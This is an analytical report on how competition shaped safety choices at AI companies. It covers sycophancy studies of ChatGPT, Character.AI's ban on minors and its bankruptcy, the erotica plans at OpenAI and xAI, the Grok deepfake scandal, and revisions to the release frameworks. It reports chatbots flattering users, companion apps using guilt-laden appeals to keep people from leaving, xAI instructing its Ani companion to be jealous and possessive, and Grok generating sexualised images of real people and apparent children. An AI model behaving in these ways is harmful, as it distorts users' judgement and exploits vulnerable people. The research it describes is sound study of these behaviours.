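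The published figures do not show how much of the slowdown came from GPT-5's personality, because a new model, new restrictions and stronger rivals all arrived within a few months. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early 2026 that ChatGPT's growth had begun to slow when GPT-5 came out, and that users had complained that the model had a colder personality and was less of an improvement in ability than they expected. OpenAI had also restricted some content in August. BGR's *ChatGPT Will Support Adult Content In December* cites a report that OpenAI told investors that time spent in the app had fallen slightly since then.

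A daily-user target also fits poorly with research that OpenAI had done with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The target also did not require heavier use, because someone who asks ChatGPT one question counts as a daily user.

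In early December Altman sent employees a second alert, a "code red". It called for better speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also wanted "better use of user signals" and thought OpenAI should lead LM Arena, a public ranking in which people pick the better of two models' answers. Tangermann took this to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy in order to compete. That is possible, since user feedback had contributed to the April failure, but OpenAI could also have used the feedback more carefully.

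LM Arena publishes a score that AI companies compete on, much as cigarette companies competed on tar ratings. The score measures which answers people like, so a model can rise in the ranking by pleasing them.

### A warmer ChatGPT

In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend (and, for adults, discuss erotica). By the end of November users could choose personalities such as "friendly", "candid" and "quirky". OpenAI said complaints from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped its next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The Information reported that OpenAI told investors growth had picked up again because these models were warmer and better at workplace tasks.

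OpenAI therefore believed that warmth brought in users, but a warm chatbot need not be sycophantic and can still tell someone that their business plan is bad. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People who found a chatbot obsequious trusted it less, and those who found it excited trusted it more. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. These are correlations, but they suggest that a company could make a chatbot more enthusiastic without making it agree with everything. They also suggest that people would not trust a chatbot less for agreeing with everything.

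OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. But the model was available only to paying customers, who had made up about 5% of users the previous summer, so the share of eligible users choosing it was closer to 2%.

Some users protested that GPT-5.2 was a poor replacement, partly because it had more safeguards to detect possible health problems and discourage emotional attachment. OpenAI had made the newer model friendlier without removing those safeguards.

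OpenAI retired GPT-4o because of safety concerns as well as low use. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer ones. The report also says GPT-4o was credited with helping to produce large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI gave up a model it associated with growth while Google was gaining on it, which is the opposite of what we would expect in a race to the bottom.

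By then, though, OpenAI risked losing few users because few still used GPT-4o, and warmer replacements were available. OpenAI retired several other models on the same day, so it might have dropped GPT-4o around then anyway. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers could still use the model in their own products.

### Do people prefer flattery?

The best-known experiments on this question are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by the forum's readers to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

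Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had randomly assigned each person a version that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

People who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. In the other two experiments, people read an imaginary conflict and a single reply, and the effects on their judgement were larger. Thinking the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change those effects.

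According to the 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, the disapproving chatbot used for comparison was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked the scolding as much as they liked the flattery. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot, and they found that people often took neutral answers as approval. They also measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back. The A/B test of HH did measure return visits, and its result was consistent with the study's, although HH differed from the older version in more than its flattery.

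In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Almost half chose one of the other two, so a less flattering product would still have customers.

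Other experiments found no demand for extra flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

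Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weaker. Even the ordinary chatbot raised 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from that leaning on average, and made their answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further towards their initial leaning.

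*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, with different instructions. One test measured how often the model agreed with the user's stated opinion. Another measured how accurately it answered factual questions when a user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer.

| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
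|---|---|---|
| **Put accuracy before agreement** | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| **None** | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| **Put agreement before accuracy** | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss public policy with the chatbot and 198 others use it to improve their emails. Participants found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version people used. Only about 50 people used each version in each study, so the researchers could have missed small differences.

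These results are mostly consistent if people dislike a chatbot that is less agreeable than they are used to but gain little from a more agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like best. They also sent their opening questions to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. If they are right, competition discourages a company from making its chatbot less flattering but does not push all companies to keep adding flattery. HH does not fit this explanation easily, because users in the A/B test preferred it. Perhaps users like flattery in a few answers but tire of it when it appears in all of them.

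The level of flattery that users like could still harm them. The approving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did. Conlon and Schwardmann's more reassuring results come mostly from economic decisions and compare using a chatbot with getting no advice. The same chatbot might therefore help someone with investments but make them less willing to apologise to a friend.

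*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Without a label, many people don't notice the flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

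## Character.AI and the protection of minors

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as a cartoon hero, a celebrity or a therapist. Its maker, Character Technologies, stopped minors from having open-ended chats with the characters in late 2025 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. Judging by the company's own accounts, the bankruptcy was mostly due to causes other than this restriction.

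### What an hour of conversation is worth

Many people use ChatGPT to get something done, whereas people use Character.AI for the conversation itself. The app charges $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls, and it added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Someone who stays longer sees more advertisements and has more reason to subscribe. In a sworn declaration, chief executive Colin Adams said the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

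Long conversations are also expensive, because the company pays for computing every time a character replies. If 12 million people each spent 60 hours a month on the app, that was 720 million hours a month. Revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, or about 0.7 cents an hour. Computing cost about $7 million a month that year, or roughly 1 cent an hour. The figures may not cover the same months, but on average an hour of chat appears to have cost more to provide than it earned.

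A teenager who chatted every evening and never paid therefore probably cost the company money. But turning that teenager away meant losing a possible future subscriber, and a smaller audience is less attractive to advertisers and investors.

Companion apps can lengthen a conversation by making it awkward to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors studied this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). (A different De Freitas co-founded Character.AI.) They had an AI model play the user on six apps, chat for a while and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. On five of the apps, the chatbot responded with an emotional appeal 37% of the time on average. It might make the user feel guilty for leaving, or hint at something they were about to miss.

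The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie and 26.5% on Character.AI. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, never used such appeals, so a companion chatbot can evidently work without them. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies designed the appeals or the characters learned them from human dialogue in their training data.

In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, the appeals increased activity after a goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was low, since most people who got an ordinary farewell left. People who stayed after an appeal tended to do so out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment, and the neediest and most controlling appeals made people more inclined to stop using the app. The experiments covered only the minutes after a goodbye, so they don't show that the tactic is profitable over a year, though a company that looked only at session length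 would conclude that it worked.

### A chatbot that Google would not release

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google kept from the public. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Google's executives cited unresolved concerns about safety and ethics. When asked about this in 2023, Shazeer guessed that large companies worried about products that can say anything and weighed the risk against the potential gain. He said a startup could move faster and that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022.

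Two Google engineers got around the company's restriction by leaving, although Google did not weaken it. They also risked less than Google did, since a scandal could damage Google's other businesses and a court can't collect more from a startup than the startup has. Competition can undo a voluntary safety choice in this way even when the firm that made it keeps it in place.

Google later made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI for its technology and rehired the founders. The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup* reported that the startup's employees had worried about how its products were affecting children.

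In October 2024 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida. The suit alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several states began investigating after Garcia filed her case. Other families sued, starting with a case in Texas that December.

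Around the time of Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI announced a reminder after an hour of use and clearer notices that the characters were not real people. It then gave users under 18 a separate, more restricted model, and in 2025 it began offering parents weekly reports on their children's use. The timing suggests that the lawsuits at least led the company to add these safeguards sooner.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death of Garcia's son.

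### The ban on open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to growing pressure from lawmakers and the many lawsuits. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* reports that minors could chat for up to two hours a day until the cut-off. Adams later gave the same figure as the average for all active users, so at first the limit would have affected only heavier users.

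No law required Character.AI to impose a complete ban, and the company said it was going further than its peers and hoped to set a precedent (Fortune, 2025). However, lawsuits had made it riskier for the company to keep teenage users. It acted without waiting for its rivals, none of which had promised to follow.

Critics doubted that the ban would change much. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Meetali Jain, a lawyer whose organisation had helped bring the families' cases, said that the company still had the same incentives when designing its product and that some adults were susceptible to manipulation too. This is a fair objection to relying on age limits alone, because a ban removes the youngest users from a product built for long use but doesn't give anyone a reason to build a different one.

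Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that a child could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate, even though the company said it checked ages in other ways. He also objected to Stories, a feature still open to minors, in which users set up scenes between AI characters. He alleged that some of these scenes involved violence or explicit romance.

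Records of users' ages were unreliable from the start. According to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026), the states' filing in the bankruptcy case counts 2.1 million US accounts whose owners had said they were under 18. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a total of more than 21.6 million US accounts from the same filing. About a tenth of the accounts would therefore belong to declared minors, but the states believe that many more children were registered as adults, all of whom a ban based on declared ages would have missed.

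### Why the company failed

The company's finances were bad before the ban and improved after it. The table's figures are in millions of dollars a month. The computing figures and the August 2026 revenue come from Adams's declaration, as reported by the technology news site 404 Media and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The mid-2025 revenue comes from PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, which put it at about $30 million a year.

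| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing** | 13.8 | 10.0 | 7.0 (January to August) |
| **Revenue** | 0.6 (January, subscriptions only) | 2.5 (mid-year) | 5.3 (August) |

Nine months after the ban, revenue was about double what it had been a few months before it. It might have grown faster with teenagers on the app. But the company was losing $8–9 million a month in August 2026, and the ban alone could explain that loss only if minors would have brought in more revenue each month than the whole company had ever earned in a month, without adding to its computing costs.

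The timing also suggests that the ban was not the main cause. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, cites a declaration by the company's banker that Character.AI had hired another bank to look for a buyer or new funding in August 2025, two months before it announced the ban. According to the declaration, the company had by then been in financial and operational trouble for years.

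Legal costs are a more plausible cause of the bankruptcy, and the company said they contributed. But computing and staff alone cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026, over $4 million more than the company's revenue in its best month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

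The lawsuits probably did more damage by deterring potential buyers and investors. The first bank approached about 28 of them. They were impressed by the product and its users, but told the company that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". The search produced one proposal, which did not lead to a deal. A company losing this much money is hard to sell in any case, and blaming lawsuits may have been a polite way to decline. Still, the bank was searching until August 2026, well after the ban, so the ban, which could reduce future claims but not those over past events, had not been enough to reassure buyers.

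In a court application, the company blamed high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. It did not list rivals among the causes, but competition may still have mattered indirectly. Koebler points out that other AI companies lose money too, but that OpenAI and Anthropic can raise more, while Google and Meta have advertising profits to spend. Because all four offer free chatbots, Character.AI would have struggled to charge its users enough to cover its costs.

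Character.AI saved money by adapting free open-weight models and renting cheaper computer chips. 404 Media described the resulting product as worse, and many employees left because they doubted the company would survive.

### A protection that a buyer could reverse

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it said the app would close unless a bidder wanted to keep it running. Disney had already hired most of the staff. It expected to spend about $180 million on those employees over three years and offered the company $20 million to license its technology, according to Rijo's *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (2026). The licence included the code for the app's safety systems, but Disney did not want the app or the users' conversations.

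Two days after the bankruptcy filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them. They listed nine conditions for any sale, including effective age checks and the removal of characters posing as doctors or therapists. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft sale contract left out all nine. The states could still ask the judge to impose them.

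In mid-November, Smirks and Pangs bid $10 million for the app, its AI models and the stored chats. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the bidder had been formed only a day earlier. The price rose at auction, and in early December Character.AI announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval, and said the service would keep running. User data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

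Leaving out minors' accounts protects their old conversations, but it doesn't stop a teenager from opening a new account. It also can't cover children the company has recorded as adults. The new owner will have a strong reason to seek more users or more revenue per user, because at the August rate the app's losses would equal the purchase price in about four months. California's companion chatbot law would still apply, but it does not ban open-ended chat for minors.

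### Where teenagers can go instead

Most American teenagers already used another chatbot when Character.AI announced that it would turn minors away. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers in September and October 2025, shortly before the announcement, found that 59% used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI and 9% Character.AI. The survey did not measure how many later switched from Character.AI to another chatbot.

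User counts are only weak evidence of how many people left. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in early 2025, while the bankruptcy declaration gives 12 million. If the lower figure dates from after the ban, the app lost about 8 million users, far more than a tenth of its audience. Either many users counted as adults were minors whom the company managed to identify, or adults left too, perhaps because the cheaper models were worse. Some of the difference may come from how each side counted, since the states' filing still gave a figure above 20 million.

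Rival services differ in how they treat minors. Anthropic bars them from Claude, while OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. In September 2025 OpenAI added parental controls, which let parents turn off the chatbot's memory and set hours when it is unavailable, and in January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. That month Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, though they could keep using its general assistant.

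A teenager who wants help with homework loses little by moving from Character.AI to ChatGPT, and probably gets more protection. But teenagers who want romantic or violent role-play may prefer a smaller companion app. In the Harvard audit, PolyBuzz and Talkie used emotional appeals about twice as often as Character.AI when users said goodbye. The audit did not test how these apps treat minors, but its findings give some reason to worry about which apps the keenest users might move to.

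Whether a single company's ban reduces harm overall depends on how many users move and how risky their new app is. Suppose half the time minors spent on Character.AI moves to other chatbots and the rest goes to something harmless. If the other chatbots are equally risky per hour, the ban halves the harm. If they are twice as risky, it makes no difference, and if they are three times as risky, it raises the harm by half. Nobody has measured these quantities for companion chatbots. In the 2020 election study, people who got a less absorbing Instagram feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some displacement is likely.

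A teenager can also stay on Character.AI by claiming to be an adult. That may be worse than moving to a rival with a version for teenagers, because the app would then drop the protections it reserves for minors. An age signal from an app store, of the kind Anthropic uses, is harder to evade with a false birthdate and carries over from one app to the next on the teenager's phone. It would not help with chatbots opened in a web browser.

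## Sexual content in ChatGPT and Grok

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for users who had verified their age, which meant the company had to work out which users were adults. Demand was already large. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) cites an estimate of 29 million active users of chatbots built for romance or sex, not counting people who used general chatbots that way.

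OpenAI twice delayed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, then shelved it in March 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released sexualised companions and loosely restricted image tools for its chatbot Grok. It tightened the restrictions on the image tools only after people had used them to digitally undress women and children in photos.

### OpenAI's 2021 ban

OpenAI had banned erotica four years earlier because of sexual content in a role-playing game that a customer ran on its text model. Steven Adler, who led product safety at the company, describes this in *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of his New York Times essay. The game was evidently AI Dungeon, the subject of Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). By one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. Some involved children, and sometimes the AI had turned the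 story sexual.

After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models. Adler writes that the company was worried about how attached people became to chatbots and how volatile sexual exchanges might affect someone with a mental illness, rather than about erotica itself. It had no tools for managing those risks, so it put off allowing erotica. The ban probably did little harm to OpenAI's business, since few other companies then sold comparable models.

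### Altman's case for erotica

In August 2025 an interviewer asked Sam Altman to name a decision that had been best for the world but not for winning the AI race. Altman said OpenAI could do things that would make people spend more time in ChatGPT and, after a long pause, gave the example that it had not added a "sex bot avatar". xAI had released one that summer, but Altman did not mention it. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* recalled the exchange two months later, when Altman announced erotica for ChatGPT.

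In October he wrote that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and was "not the elected moral police of the world", and he compared the new policy to film ratings. He did not point to a rival then either.

OpenAI had clear commercial motives. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) notes that the announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. Nick Turley sent his "Code Orange" message the same month, but the reported parts do not mention erotica. Zilan Qian, who studies dating chatbots, told O'Brien that erotica would bring OpenAI "quick money". OpenAI was losing so much money that it would have wanted this revenue even without competitors.

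Altman's argument should still be judged on its merits. An adult who asks for a sexual story and gets one harms nobody else. If OpenAI banned erotica only because it could not handle it safely, lifting the ban once it could would change the product without making it less safe. Adler accepted much of this, but objected that Altman had given little evidence that ChatGPT's mental health problems were under control. He wanted OpenAI to publish regular figures showing whether they were.

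Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers and now works at Anthropic, was less worried about erotica than about romantic relationships with a chatbot. She thought such relationships could make people vulnerable to the company that runs the chatbot. On her view, a chatbot that writes an explicit scene on request might do less harm than one that avoids sexual content but acts hurt when its user logs off.

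The argument that adults should be free to use sexual content doesn't apply to sexualised pictures of real people. The person shown has not consented, so the harm is an externality whatever the user's age.

### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

OpenAI first promised ChatGPT's adult mode for December 2025, then for early 2026. In March it delayed the feature again to work on higher priorities, and later that month it told the Financial Times that the feature was on hold indefinitely, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the plan already covered only text by then.

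Keeping minors out was the most concrete obstacle. At one point OpenAI's age-estimation software mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let in about 12 million of them. OpenAI said that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The company could have treated more users of uncertain age as minors, but that would have turned away more adults or made them prove their age.

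OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan for an erotic mode in January. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that they expected users to become unhealthily dependent on it emotionally and minors to find ways to access it. One adviser said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

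OpenAI's engineers had trained their models to avoid sexual content. When they added it to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some employees asked what sexual content had to do with OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

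OpenAI's stated reason was that it first wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment. That is close to Adler's position, but it doesn't explain why the company had announced the feature without that research.

The timing suggests that money also mattered. In the same week, OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT. Axios linked all three decisions to a shift towards business customers as Anthropic gained on OpenAI and OpenAI prepared to go public. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he saw dropping the erotica plan as primarily "a pure business decision". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had gained ground in coding and business sales while OpenAI missed several monthly targets.

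Nobody has reported an OpenAI executive saying that offering erotica would drive business customers to Anthropic. OpenAI had a faulty age check and faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, so it might well have held the feature back even if Anthropic had not existed.

As of September 2026, the feature had no launch date and ChatGPT still limited erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article. OpenAI had meanwhile tightened its rules for young users. Bonifacic reported in August that OpenAI would try to enrol them all in the stricter mode automatically (*ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, 2026).

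### How xAI loosened Grok

xAI once had a protection of its own. It told the people who reviewed Grok's answers to skip sexual material, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 the company had changed that rule, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation based on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X.

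After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk spent much of his time at xAI. In meetings he promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to Grok. Within weeks the company released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. xAI gave it hidden instructions to be jealous and possessive and to expect the user's undivided adoration. The instructions for other companions also used emotion to keep people talking. The Harvard researchers could not tell whether the makers of other companion apps had designed such appeals, but xAI wrote them into Ani's instructions.

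In December xAI built Grok's image editor into X, its social network, where anyone with an account could use it. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of the year. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

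Competition was part of xAI's motive. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in the app stores, which Siddiqui and colleagues call a sore spot for Musk. The biggest AI companies mostly kept strict limits on images of real people, so xAI was trying to stand out rather than match a rival's lower standards. Musk had marketed Grok as edgy from the start, and his own taste was probably part of the motive too.

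### What made xAI retreat

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Critics said xAI was now charging for the abuse. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes in places where such images are illegal, and xAI promised the same for the separate Grok app. The Washington Post found that Americans could still make such images in the app.

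Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) credited regulators with forcing the change. Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union all opened investigations that month. Apple also put private pressure on xAI. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, it rejected xAI's first attempted fix and warned that it might remove Grok, then accepted a second version. Apple's threat was more immediate than an investigation that could last for years, but the order of events in January is too unclear to show which mattered more. It is also unclear whether advertisers played any part. Users as a group did not force the retreat, because Grok was gaining users.

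In February Reuters found that Grok's account on X had stopped making such images but that the chatbot still made them when asked. The European investigation was still open in early December, the week an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, suggests that Europe needed to enforce its existing law more than it needed a new rule. The existing law already required X to assess the risks of its services, and X had filed three annual reports without mentioning Grok.

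### What Grok gained and lost

Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 1.9% in January 2025 to 14% in December and 17.8% in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). About three-quarters of this gain therefore came before the scandal over sexualized images, though some of it came after Ani launched. An analyst at Emarketer thought the main cause was X, which promotes Grok in its navigation bar and bundles it with paid subscriptions.

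The scandal coincided with a jump in use. Average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. X's head of product reported that engagement over four days in early January was the highest in the site's history, though The New York Times (2026) noted that he did not mention the images. Downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to data cited by Social Media Today. The new limits may have driven people away, or the publicity may have faded.

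Herald Business, citing The Information, reports that two former xAI employees said sexual content made up more than half of Grok's traffic. They also said that some engineers left because of this content.

None of this shows that xAI made money from the policy, and the costs are still growing. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX later warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) puts the company's reserve for possible litigation losses at over $500 million.

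### Meta's chatbot guidelines

Meta shows that a company can loosen its rules without responding to a particular rival. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Questions from Reuters were enough to make the company remove those passages, when no court or regulator had ordered it to. Reuters also reported that Mark Zuckerberg had complained to product managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. People spend less time with a boring chatbot even if they don't switch to a competitor.

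### Business customers and consumers' time

Whether sexual content is profitable depends partly on what else a company sells. Suppose, using invented figures, that it would bring in $200 million a year from consumers but put off enough business customers to cost 2% of business sales. A company that sells $15 billion a year to businesses would lose $300 million of those sales, leaving it $100 million worse off. One that sells them $1 billion would lose only $20 million, leaving it $180 million better off. Two companies under competitive pressure can therefore face the same consumer demand and make opposite choices. A strong rival in the business market makes the first company more careful, because customers who are put off can switch to that rival.

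Investors can have a similar effect. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that the Grok scandal alarmed OpenAI's investors, which made OpenAI more cautious. But investors don't reliably demand caution. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares, and it kept Grok's "Spicy" image mode and listed it among the risks in its filing, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*.

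The demand that OpenAI chose not to meet also remains. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios that smaller, more entrepreneurial companies would take the market. Such companies have no large business customers to offend, but they still need payment processors. Civitai, a site for AI-generated art, had allowed sexual content since its launch. In 2025, under pressure from card processors and a new federal law, it stopped users from making deepfakes of real people, and engagement dropped.

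## Release rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI could shelve erotica and still release new models. A safety framework, however, can delay a whole model, because the company promises not to release a dangerous model to customers until suitable safeguards are in place.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test major new models for abilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The tests cover biology and chemistry, hacking, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model has "High" capability if, for instance, it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI needs safeguards even to continue developing a model at the next level, "Critical". A group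 of senior staff makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can overrule the decision.

If a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready, customers wait longer for it, and they have little reason to reward a delay that mostly protects strangers. But a catastrophe could hurt every AI company, as in the race models, so the companies share an interest in caution.

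State laws now require large developers to publish frameworks, but the companies still choose most of what they promise. OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance and says its own practices go further than the law requires (OpenAI, 2026).

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their frameworks to take account of competitors. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* with its 2025 replacement, and the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with the 2026 version.

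| | Earlier wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | December 2023: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | April 2025: if a rival lacks comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| **Anthropic** | May 2025: if security falls short of the required standard, "we will pause training" | February 2026: on the stronger safeguards it recommends to the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

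### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's 2023 rule on releases was based on the risk left after safeguards and made no exception for what competitors did. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full framework also covers a rival that develops such a system without releasing it.

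Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards in that area, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

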